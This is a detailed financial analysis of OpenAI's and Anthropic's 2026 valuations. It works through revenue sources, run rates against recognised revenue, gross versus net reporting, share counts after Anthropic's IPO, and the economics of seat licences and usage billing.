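# Whether AI companies' revenues can justify their valuations

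## What investors have paid for and how the companies earn money

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability. The two best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT assistant, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google trains comparable models, but its shareholders buy them bundled with a search engine and a cloud business, so the models have no separate price. By early December 2026, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each. Their revenues were far smaller. Anthropic's was $16.2 billion in the first half of the year, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The question is whether revenues of that size, or what they grow into, can support such valuations.

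### Where the money comes from

Employers buy seat licences, which cost a fixed fee per named user per month or year. Software firms and other heavy users mostly pay usage charges, which rise with the amount of work the model does. Individuals buy subscriptions. AI developers also sell industry suites, which package a product with data connections and workflows for one field, such as law or finance. They also charge for services, mainly for engineers to install a model in a customer's own systems. Advertising is a more recent source of revenue.

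When OpenAI (2026) announced its March 2026 funding round, it claimed more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers. On those figures, roughly seventeen in eighteen users paid nothing, which helps explain why the company wants advertisers. Business customers brought in a little over 40% of revenue at the time, and OpenAI expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. By November, ahead of that schedule, enterprise sales made up most of its revenue, as Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

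Developers that charge by usage measure and price what goes into a model and what comes out in tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare one may be several, and four tokens make very roughly three words of English prose. Developers quote prices per million tokens and generally charge more for output than for input. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a lawyer who sends a 20,000-token contract and gets back a 2,000-token summary pays 10 cents for the input and 5 cents for the output. Such charges add up to large sums only at high volume. OpenAI's programming interface, through which other companies' software calls its models, was handling more than 15 billion tokens a minute in March.

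Tokens also matter for fixed-fee customers because the model uses computing capacity on every token. If a customer on a usage charge doubles their usage, their bill doubles too, but if they have a seat licence, the developer's costs rise while the fee stays the same, unless the contract limits usage.

### What a valuation claims

A share is a claim on cash. The owner gets money back through dividends, or when the company buys back its own stock, or by selling to somebody else who expects those payments. So the worth of the whole company comes down to the cash it will eventually have left for its owners. Cash that arrives late is worth less than cash today: the investor could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime, and the cash may never arrive at all. Discounting folds both considerations into one annual rate. At a rate *r*, a payment *C* due in *t* years has a present value of

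*C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

and the value of a company is the sum of such terms over all its future years. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today at a rate of 10%, and about $25 at 15%. For a company whose profits lie mostly in the 2030s, then, a disagreement about the rate alone can shift the answer by a third, before anyone has argued about the forecast.

Buyers of Anthropic's class A stock get a claim on its income but rather little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Only class A and N shares carry economic rights,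 so classes T, F and E, which carry certain votes, don't count in a valuation. It is hard to say how much these arrangements should lower the price of the stock.

"Valuation" can refer to several numbers. In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to a small group of investors. The post-money valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation. Anthropic (2026) reported that it raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Investors paid $65 billion for just under 7% of the company, and the other $900 billion comes from applying their price to shares that did not change hands. Private investors also tend to buy preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold at a low price. Applying the price of a preferred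 share to ordinary shares therefore overstates the total.

Once a company lists on an exchange, its market capitalisation is the current share price multiplied by the number of existing shares. Its fully diluted value also counts the shares that would exist if options and convertible securities became shares. The two can differ greatly at a young company that pays its staff partly in options. Post-money valuations normally use the diluted count, so the fully diluted value is the better figure to compare with them after a listing.

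### Anthropic's price, from private rounds to Nasdaq

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion that May. Each round at least doubled the previous valuation, and the valuation rose nearly sixteenfold in fourteen months. Little of this increase was new cash. The $65 billion raised in May, for example, was about a ninth of the increase since February.

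The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. Three different totals for the money it raised are in circulation, and all of them are right:

- The basic offer of 980 million shares came to $81.3 billion. That was the largest IPO on record, ahead of the roughly $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June.
- The banks running the sale then used their option on another 147 million shares, which lifted the public offering to $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of this, and Anthropic itself received about $91.6 billion before fees.
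- Seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting class N stock privately at the same price, for a grand total of $119.5 billion. Several of these buyers sell chips or cloud capacity to AI developers, so some of the money may well find its way back to them.

People close to the company had disagreed widely about its valuation. In early November, some of its investors thought the hoped-for $1.5 trillion was unrealistic, and one shareholder suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Earlier expectations had reached $2 trillion.

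Anthropic's share price has not settled since its Nasdaq listing. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. The following week they fell to $73.85, well below the offer price, before closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached a new high of $124.17, then dropped within minutes. The latest available price, from 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, is $114.44 at 9:47 that morning in New York, down from the previous day's close of about $121.

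Anthropic's share price rose 68% from its low to its high in less than two weeks. Careful estimates of the company's profits in the 2030s are unlikely to have changed that much over the same days. Part of the explanation may be that the public offering put only 1.127 billion shares on the market, a small fraction of the company, and trades in those shares set the price for all the rest. Some of the demand is also unrelated to revenue, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December and funds that track the index will have to buy the stock whatever its price.

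### One closing price, two valuations

Reports of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading range from $1.3 trillion to above $2 trillion. Part of the range comes from using prices at different times of day. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) used the opening price, which implied a value of $2 trillion. But reports also give different values at the same closing price. An Associated Press tally in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives $1.27 trillion, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, agrees with the lower figure. Dividing each value by its share price gives the number of shares it is based on.

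| Report | Moment | Share price | Reported value | Implied shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | Offer | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion |
| The Straits Times | Opening | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | 18.0 billion |
| The Straits Times | Close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion |
| Cameron | Close | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | 13.1 billion |

So one group of figures is based on about 18 billion shares and the other on about 13 billion. Cameron uses both in one sentence, writing that the valuation passed $2 trillion and then fell to $1.27 trillion by the close. That would be a fall of more than a third, but the share price fell 13% from its opening level.

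The larger number looks like a fully diluted count and the smaller one like a count of shares already issued, though known employee awards explain only part of the difference. Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options and over 1.1 billion other stock awards, which together make up about 2.9 billion of the roughly 5 billion difference. Class N stock might account for some of the rest, though this is a guess. It has the same claim on profits as class A but does not trade on Nasdaq, so a data service that counted only the listed class would miss it.

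The 18 billion share count is better for comparing the price with future profits. Employees can exercise their options at an average of $2.91, so with the shares above $100, nearly all of them will eventually do so, and the profits will be divided among more shares. At $114.44 a share, the company is worth about $2.1 trillion using this count, compared with $1.5 trillion using the lower one.

The choice of share count also changes how much Anthropic's value appears to have grown by the IPO. With 13.1 billion shares, the offer price valued the company at $1.08 trillion, almost exactly May's $965 billion plus the cash it had just raised. On that count, six months of very fast growth would have added nothing to its value. On the diluted count, the IPO valuation was more than 40% above May's, even after subtracting the new cash.

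### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI's valuation depends on what a few large investors will agree to, because the company has no daily share price. On 31 March 2026 it closed a round of $122 billion in committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic's valuation overtook OpenAI's in May.

By September OpenAI had postponed its own listing and was seeking private funding in the meantime. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to "get our feet under us" first (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). Investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). At the end of the month it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, excluding the new money, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg,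 in a story carried by The Straits Times (2026, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*).

OpenAI then cut the target to as much as $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and on 6 November investors wired a first $11 billion. A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a higher figure from CNBC. On 1 December, however, the Financial Times still put the sum at about $11 billion. It also reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and now planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to a summary in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The lower figure is safer because it is more recent and consistent with the original report.

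Investors complained to the newspaper about OpenAI's opaque finances and how fast it spends cash, and one adviser had found no wealthy clients who wanted to take part. Anthropic's listing made this worse by giving investors another company to invest in. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," said an investor in both companies, whom Landymore quotes from the same article.

The evidence for OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is therefore thin. The figure comes from buyers of less than 1% of the company, and OpenAI found fewer buyers than it wanted. Its last completed round valued it at $852 billion.

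### How to test the price

The prices to test are about $2.1 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, with $852 billion as a more cautious figure for OpenAI. The procedure is the same for both companies.

1. Read the revenue figures. Find out what period each one covers, whether the company actually recorded the income or multiplied up a good month, and whether the figure includes money that a reseller keeps.
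2. Estimate each source of income separately, from the number of customers and what each of them pays.
3. Subtract the costs. The largest is compute, the computing capacity that a developer uses to train models and to run them for customers.
4. Set what is left against the company's purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not it uses it. If there is a shortfall, ask who will finance it and for how long.
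5. Work back from the price to the required revenue, meaning the revenue the company must one day reach for today's buyer to earn a normal return.
6. Ask whether customers have that much to spend, and what they would have to gain from the models to go on spending it.

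## Reading the revenue figures

Anthropic recorded revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. Other reports put its annualized revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. The press first reported OpenAI's annualized revenue for September as nearly $70 billion, then nine days later as about $50 billion, though its sales had not changed. Such differences come mostly from which period's revenue is multiplied to get an annual figure and whether the total includes money that a reseller keeps.

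### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is income that accounting rules allow a company to record for a past period, generally only as it delivers the service. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company records $100 a month, even though it already has the cash. It records usage charges as the customer uses the model. Anthropic's $16.956 billion is recognised revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, takes the figure from Anthropic's prospectus.

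A run rate is revenue over a short recent period multiplied up to a full year, often one month's sales times twelve. When sales are steady, the run rate and the year's recognised revenue are the same. When sales grow quickly, they come apart. Suppose a company sells $100 million in January and 20% more every month after that. In December it sells $743 million, so its run rate is $8.9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year is only $4.0 billion. More generally, if sales grow by a fraction *g* each month, December's run rate divided by the calendar year's revenue is

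12*g*(1 + *g*)^11 / ((1 + *g*)^12 − 1)

This comes to 1.1 at growth of 2% a month, 1.6 at 10% and about 2.3 at 20%.

Anthropic's actual gap for 2025 was in this range. It recorded about $4.6 billion in revenue that year, but by year-end it was announcing a run rate above $9 billion, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI expects a similar gap for 2026, with about $35 billion in actual revenue and a run rate of $70 billion or more at the end of December.

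A run rate therefore overstates a growing company's past revenue, and it can badly understate revenue over the coming months. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its run rate at the start of the year.

Once a company publishes its accounts, readers can check its run rates against them. If Anthropic's run rate rose smoothly from $65 billion at the end of July to Sacra's estimate of $80 billion at the end of October, it grew by about 7% a month. Extending that growth rate back to the start of July gives third-quarter revenue of just under $16.9 billion, within 1% of what the company recorded.

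OpenAI's figures are less consistent. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its run rate was about $40 billion in July and almost $50 billion in September. If each run rate was that month's sales times twelve, sales were $3.3 billion in July and $4.2 billion in September, which leaves only $2.5 billion for August, even though sales were rising. Rounding may explain some of the discrepancy. OpenAI may also have based the July figure on the last days of the month, when sales were highest.

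### Choosing the period

No accounting standard sets the period used to calculate a run rate, so a company can choose one with strong sales. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said in early December that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached a run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. If the higher figure is based on that day alone, advertisers spent about $8.2 million that day, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day, and the extra $2.7 million added $1 billion to the run rate.

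The abbreviation ARR causes more confusion because it stands for two things. *“ARR” stands for “Fraud”* (Maddox, 2026) distinguishes annual recurring revenue, which comes from yearly contracts that customers can be expected to renew, from annualised run-rate revenue, which is any recent sales figure scaled up to a full year. Annual recurring revenue is much better evidence of next year's revenue, but people use the terms interchangeably. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which broke the news of OpenAI's near-$70 billion, used both for the same number.

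Most of Anthropic's revenue is not contractually recurring. Usage charges made up 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their usage from one month to the next. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to record, equal to about two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

### A sale through a cloud reseller

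Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a share and passes the rest to the developer. Under gross reporting, the developer records everything the customer paid as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as an expense, while under net reporting it records only the part it receives.

Anthropic reports gross. It pays its cloud partners about 16% of each dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. A $100 sale on those terms would look like this under each method:

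| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer records as revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Developer records as the reseller's share | $16 | – |
| Developer has left | $84 | $84 |

The developer ends up with the same cash either way, but ratios that use revenue change. If the computing for this sale costs $40, the developer has $44 left, which is 44% of gross revenue but 52% of net revenue. A company that reports gross therefore looks bigger and less profitable than an identical company that reports net.

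Whether a company reports the full price of a sale or only its share depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product, according to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Companies can't simply pick the more flattering method. Anthropic treats the cloud companies as a distribution channel for its own product, so it counts the full price. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Both approaches comply with American accounting rules.

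### OpenAI's $50 billion and $70 billion

On 29 September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. On 8 October, the reported figure changed to $50 billion. The higher figure added back the money that OpenAI's partners keep, in an attempt to give investors the number they had wanted for comparison with Anthropic's.

The adjustment is oddly large, though. If OpenAI's partners took 16%, as Anthropic's do, they would have to sell $125 billion of its services a year to keep $20 billion. Even if partners had sold all $70 billion, their average cut would be 29%. A large part of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who mostly pay OpenAI directly, so the true cut must be a good deal higher. Presumably Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, keeps most of what its customers pay for them. If so, much of the extra $20 billion is better described as Microsoft's revenue.

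董 reports that investors who tried the conversion themselves concluded that they didn't have enough information to do it accurately. Reports also disagree on what OpenAI leaves out. According to the Reuters story, OpenAI excludes sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while Mills writes that it counts its own share of certain partner sales.

Anthropic's figures are easier to convert to OpenAI's method, because both necessary numbers are available. Cloud partners accounted for about half of Anthropic's revenue last year and took 16% of that half, or 8% of the total. If those proportions still hold, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $15.6 billion under net reporting, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, and its lead would shrink from 70% to 56%. The $50 billion figure is the right one for judging what OpenAI is worth, since money a partner keeps can't pay OpenAI's bills or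 reach its shareholders.

The change of method may also have inflated OpenAI's reported growth. Mills's first article reported that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Growth of 70% to $70 billion implies a starting figure of about $41 billion, close to the $40 billion that Bloomberg reported in August, apparently using OpenAI's own method. Some of the 70% may therefore come from comparing a net figure with a gross one.

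### Two years of quarterly revenue

The table below uses recognised revenue, with Anthropic's figures gross and OpenAI's net. Anthropic's figures come from its filings, as reported by Sacra and, for the third quarter of 2025, by The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Its revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full year's $4.585 billion minus the first nine months' $2.545 billion. OpenAI publishes no quarterly accounts, so its figures, which start in 2026, come from press reports and Sacra's *OpenAI*. Growth is relative to the previous quarter.

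| Period | Anthropic revenue | Growth | OpenAI revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about $1.1 billion | – | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | about $1.4 billion | – | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about 46% | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $5.7 billion | – |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $10 billion | 49% |

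Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter. By the third, the two companies were growing at almost the same rate, but because Anthropic started from a larger base, its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion while OpenAI's rose by $3.3 billion. The gap widened from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion.

Anthropic's 47% growth is low compared with the two quarters before it but about the same as at the end of 2025, so the faster growth in the first half of 2026 may have been the exception.

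Growth also appears to have slowed further during the third quarter. Comparing that quarter's total with the second quarter's measures growth from mid-May to mid-August, so Anthropic's run rates give a more recent picture. Its run rate passed $47 billion in May, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), and rose by around 15% a month to reach $65 billion at the end of July. After that it rose by about 7% a month. If that pace continues, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $21 billion, only 22% more than in the third. To reach the $100 billion that Reuters' sources expected by the end of the year, the run rate would have to grow by about 12% a month in November and December.

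### Why Anthropic slowed and OpenAI sped up

A larger company needs more new sales to grow by the same percentage, so some slowdown was inevitable. But size can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic's slowdown, because its growth also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his public valuations of companies, gives three causes in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026): OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic lacked computing capacity, and some businesses moved to cheaper open models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts more weight on the products, saying that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, that its Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that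 customers use less AI in the summer quarter, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

The evidence that Anthropic lost market share is fairly good. OpenAI's growth jumped from 18% to 49% in the same quarter, and Mills's sources said its sales to businesses, Anthropic's main market, had more than doubled since July. According to the Bloomberg report that PYMNTS summarises, OpenAI's coding software, subscriptions and advertising all contributed to the faster growth. But Anthropic's revenue kept rising by billions of dollars, so OpenAI probably won much of the new spending without taking many of Anthropic's existing customers.

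The same jump counts against the seasonal explanation. A summer lull in business use ought to have slowed OpenAI's business sales too.

The evidence on capacity is mixed. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests it was short of capacity. Yet it also cut prices, and a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to do that unless competitors force it to. Anthropic estimated that the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. If customers had used the models just as much without the cuts, growth would have been about 52%. The direct effect of the price cuts therefore explains only a small part of the fall in growth from 144%.

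### Business customers overtake consumers at OpenAI

Businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue rose from a little over 40% in March to more than half by November. Exactly when they overtook consumers is unclear. Sacra also puts their share above 50%, but gives no date.

By mid-August, OpenAI's business run rate had risen 50% since the start of the quarter and its total run rate 35%, according to Sacra. That would raise the business share by about a ninth, so if it was between 42% and 45% at the end of June, it was between 47% and 50% by mid-August. Business probably passed half of the total run rate in late summer or early autumn.

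The date when business revenue overtakes consumer revenue also depends on the accounting method. Cloud companies sell OpenAI's models to businesses, so the gross method, which adds back the cloud companies' share, raises business revenue but not consumer revenue. If businesses accounted for exactly half of the $50 billion run rate, they would account for 64% of the $70 billion gross figure. Business revenue would therefore have overtaken consumer revenue earlier under the gross method.

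OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, according to Mills's sources. Businesses still made up a growing share of the company's revenue because their spending grew even faster.

### Pricing a company by its run rate

In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Damodaran published a post called "From Eyeballs to Annual Run Rates". The title refers to the late 1990s, when investors priced websites by their number of visitors. Damodaran argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them, using "buzzy metrics" such as run rates. Valuing a company means estimating the cash it will produce, as in the discounting formula above. Pricing it means looking at what people are paying for similar companies, usually as a multiple of some measure, and applying the same multiple. A buyer can do this without estimating how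 much of the revenue will be left after costs.

The choice of revenue measure can substantially change a company's valuation multiple. At $2.1 trillion, Anthropic is worth about 26 times its October run rate. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth 25 times its September run rate if that was $50 billion, but only 18 times if it was $70 billion. An investor who believed the $70 billion figure could have concluded that OpenAI was cheap compared with Anthropic. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when that figure appeared.

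Some evidence suggests that investors price the two companies against each other. Both are worth about 31 times their annualized third-quarter revenue (the quarter's revenue multiplied by four), although their costs and customers differ. This may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's share price has moved so much since the listing that the multiples would not have matched in most weeks.

Public markets react to run rates too. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* that the Nasdaq 100 fell by 1.4% and an index of chipmakers by 3.4% on the day OpenAI's figure was corrected. Other news may have contributed, but the correction did not mean that OpenAI had sold less than investors had thought.

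董 relays comments to Bloomberg in which Damodaran compared the attention to run rates to studying a kindergartner's report card. In his view, gross and net reporting are both acceptable if each company is consistent and clear about its method. Arguments over method distract from the bigger question of how much these companies must sell to cover their spending and support valuations above $1 trillion.

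A run rate is still useful, though that is a good objection to treating it as a valuation. Somebody valuing Anthropic at the end of 2025 could have started from $4.6 billion of recognised revenue or a run rate of $9 billion, and the run rate was much closer to what followed. Anyone who forecasts a company's cash flows needs to know its current sales, and in a business that can more than double in a quarter, last year's accounts are out of date before they appear. Anthropic's run rates have also agreed well with its later accounts.

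Quarterly accounts now remove most of this guesswork for Anthropic, and even its early figures can be close to the reported ones. The company told investors in mid-October that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% to $16.8bn* (2026), and the amended prospectus raised that by less than 1%. Until OpenAI lists, outsiders will have to rely on run rates and leaked totals for its sales, and should check which month and accounting method each figure is based on.

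## Estimating what seat licences bring in

Seat licences are the easiest source of income for an outsider to estimate. AI developers publish their prices, and from time to time they announce how many business users they have. The calculation is

annual seat revenue = *N* × 12*p* × *d*

where *N* is the number of paid seats, *p* is the list price per month and *d* is the share of the list price that customers actually pay. A hundred seats at a list price of $20, sold at a 10% discount, bring in 100 × $240 × 0.9 = $21,600 a year. The discount is the hardest of these numbers to find, because large employers negotiate theirs in private. Setting *d* to 1 gives revenue at full list price, which is probably somewhat too high.

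### What a seat costs

OpenAI and Anthropic charge smaller businesses the same prices. Each sells a standard seat and a premium seat with a larger usage allowance, and takes a fifth off for customers who commit to a year. The prices below are per user per month. The Enterprise price comes from Sacra, and the rest come from OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* and *ChatGPT Business overview* and Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*

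| Plan | Annual billing | Monthly billing | Usage in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business, standard | $20 | $25 | Up to a limit |
| ChatGPT Business, premium | $100 | $125 | Up to a higher limit |
| Claude Team, standard | $20 | $25 | Up to a limit |
| Claude Team, premium | $100 | $125 | Up to a higher limit |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 | – | None |

Anthropic lowered its Team prices in January 2026, according to *Updates to Claude Team* (2026). OpenAI followed in April, lowering the annual-billing price of ChatGPT Business from $25 to $20, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI brings usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans*. After a cut of that size, a company must sell 25% more seats to bring in the same revenue. Neither company can easily raise its price again while a rival offers a similar product at the same price.

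Microsoft charges large employers more. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook, has a list price of $30 a month, on top of what the employer pays for the office software.

### OpenAI's 9 million business users

In February 2026 OpenAI reported 9 million paying business users. At list prices of $20 to $25 per user a month, they would bring in $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The upper figure is the better estimate for February, because OpenAI had not yet cut the annual-billing price to $20.

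Even at list price, standard seats would bring in only $2.7 billion, about 12% of OpenAI's annualized revenue and a little over a quarter of its business revenue. The company recorded $5.7 billion in the first quarter, or $22.8 billion annualized, and a little over 40% of that, perhaps $9.5 billion, came from businesses.

More expensive seats could fill part of the gap. If a fifth of the 9 million paid today's premium price of $100 a month and the rest paid $20, the average would be $36 and the total $3.9 billion a year. But for seats alone to account for $9.5 billion, the average user would have to pay $88 a month, not far below the premium price. More likely, most of OpenAI's business revenue already came from usage, through the programming interface or on top of enterprise contracts.

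The gap has probably widened since February. By September OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion, about half of it from businesses. If the number of business seats had doubled since February, to 18 million, they would bring in $4.3 billion a year at $20 a month each, or 17% of business revenue and 9% of the total. To reach $25 billion from standard seats alone, OpenAI would need about 104 million of them, more than eleven times as many as it had in February.

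Microsoft's sales from about the same time give some idea of how hard seats are to sell. The company told investors in January 2026 that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, worth $5.4 billion a year at list price, or twice OpenAI's figure. Yet only about one in thirty of its more than 450 million commercial seats for office software came with Copilot, even though Microsoft already had contracts with all the employers buying those seats and had been selling Copilot for more than two years.

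### Why flat fees fit AI badly

A fixed fee per user works well for ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, because an extra hour of use costs the seller almost nothing. An AI developer's costs, by contrast, rise with every token its models process.

Suppose an employer buys 100 seats at $20 each, for $2,000 a month. Ninety people use the assistant lightly and cost the developer $5 each. Ten use it all day and cost $150 each. The total cost is $1,950, which leaves the developer $50. If those ten people double their usage, the developer loses $1,450 a month, although the number of seats and the fee have stayed the same.

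Raising the fee to $35 for everybody would just cover the loss if nobody cancelled. But light users get little out of the product and would be the first to drop it at that price. The remaining users would then cost more on average, so the fee would have to rise again. Insurers call this adverse selection, where a single price attracts mainly the customers who cost the most to serve.

Developers usually deal with this by limiting usage. If the developer in the example stopped each heavy user at $40 of computing, it would make $1,150 a month instead of losing money. Anthropic's Team plan limits each member's usage per five-hour session and per week. Members can't share their unused allowance, so heavy users can't use up what the developer saves on light users.

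A hard limit also annoys the people who value the product most, so developers sell them larger allowances. On Anthropic's Team plan, a standard seat includes 1.25 times the session allowance of Claude Pro, the company's $20 plan for individuals, and a premium seat includes 6.25 times. A premium seat therefore has five times the allowance of a standard seat, at five times the price.

Both companies sell credits for use beyond the limit. On ChatGPT Business, OpenAI applies each seat's included allowance first and then draws on credits that the employer has bought for the whole workspace. The flat fee then becomes a minimum payment, and the customer pays for additional usage on top of it.

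OpenAI went further in April, when it began selling seats for Codex, its coding agent, with no fixed fee, so that customers paid only for usage. But from 24 June it stopped offering them to new ChatGPT Business customers, as OpenAI's *Managing legacy Codex seats in ChatGPT Business* explains, and new customers now choose between standard and premium seats. The move towards usage charges has therefore not been consistent, possibly because small firms want bills they can predict.

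Anthropic allows at most 150 seats on a Team plan, and since August OpenAI has allowed at most 200 on a new ChatGPT Business subscription. Firms that need more seats have to take an enterprise contract, where usage charges matter much more. Some of OpenAI's enterprise agreements price usage in dollars at contracted token rates and others use credits, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*.

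### A bill on Anthropic's enterprise plan

Anthropic's current Enterprise plan charges separately for seats and usage. The $20 seat gives an employee access to the Claude assistant, the coding agent Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work, but includes no usage. Anthropic charges for every token on top, at the same rates developers pay for direct access to its models, according to its *What is the Enterprise plan?*

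How a customer pays depends on how it bought the plan. A firm that signs up online must take at least 20 seats and buy usage credits in advance. Its employees share one balance, and when it runs out, they lose access until the firm buys more. A firm that buys through Anthropic's sales staff must take at least 50 seats, but Anthropic invoices it monthly for what its employees use. Both kinds of customer can set spending limits for the whole organisation or for individual employees.

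Some published averages allow a rough estimate of a customer's bill. Morph, a software vendor that cites Anthropic's documentation, puts Claude Code usage at $150 to $250 per developer per month. Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). For example, a firm might have 30 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month and 70 other employees who each use $50.

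| Monthly charge | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 100 × $20 | $2,000 |
| Developers' usage | 30 × $200 | $6,000 |
| Other employees' usage | 70 × $50 | $3,500 |
| Total | | $11,500 |

Seats make up 17% of this customer's bill, so an estimate based on seat counts alone would miss 83% of what Anthropic earns from the customer.

If the same firm put its developers on premium Team seats and everyone else on standard ones, it would pay $4,400 a month, as long as nobody went over a limit. Anthropic evidently prefers the other arrangement for large customers. Some enterprise customers are still on older plans with a flat fee and an included allowance, but Anthropic no longer sells these and will move each customer to the new plan at its next renewal, according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*.

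### Anthropic's subscription revenue

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic received $6.9 billion from subscriptions, or 21% of its revenue, and the remaining $26.3 billion from usage charges, according to figures Sacra took from the amended prospectus.

The subscription figure is larger than Anthropic's income from seat licences because it also includes individual subscribers. They pay $20 a month for Claude Pro and $100 or $200 for Claude Max, which has higher usage limits.

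It is less clear whether the figures count the usage that enterprise customers pay for on top of their seats as usage charges or as subscription income. Usage charges would be the natural category, since Anthropic meters those tokens like any others. To calculate its run rate, the company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers on usage charges by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12 and adds the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). But enterprise customers pay in both ways, so this method doesn't show which category their extra usage falls into.

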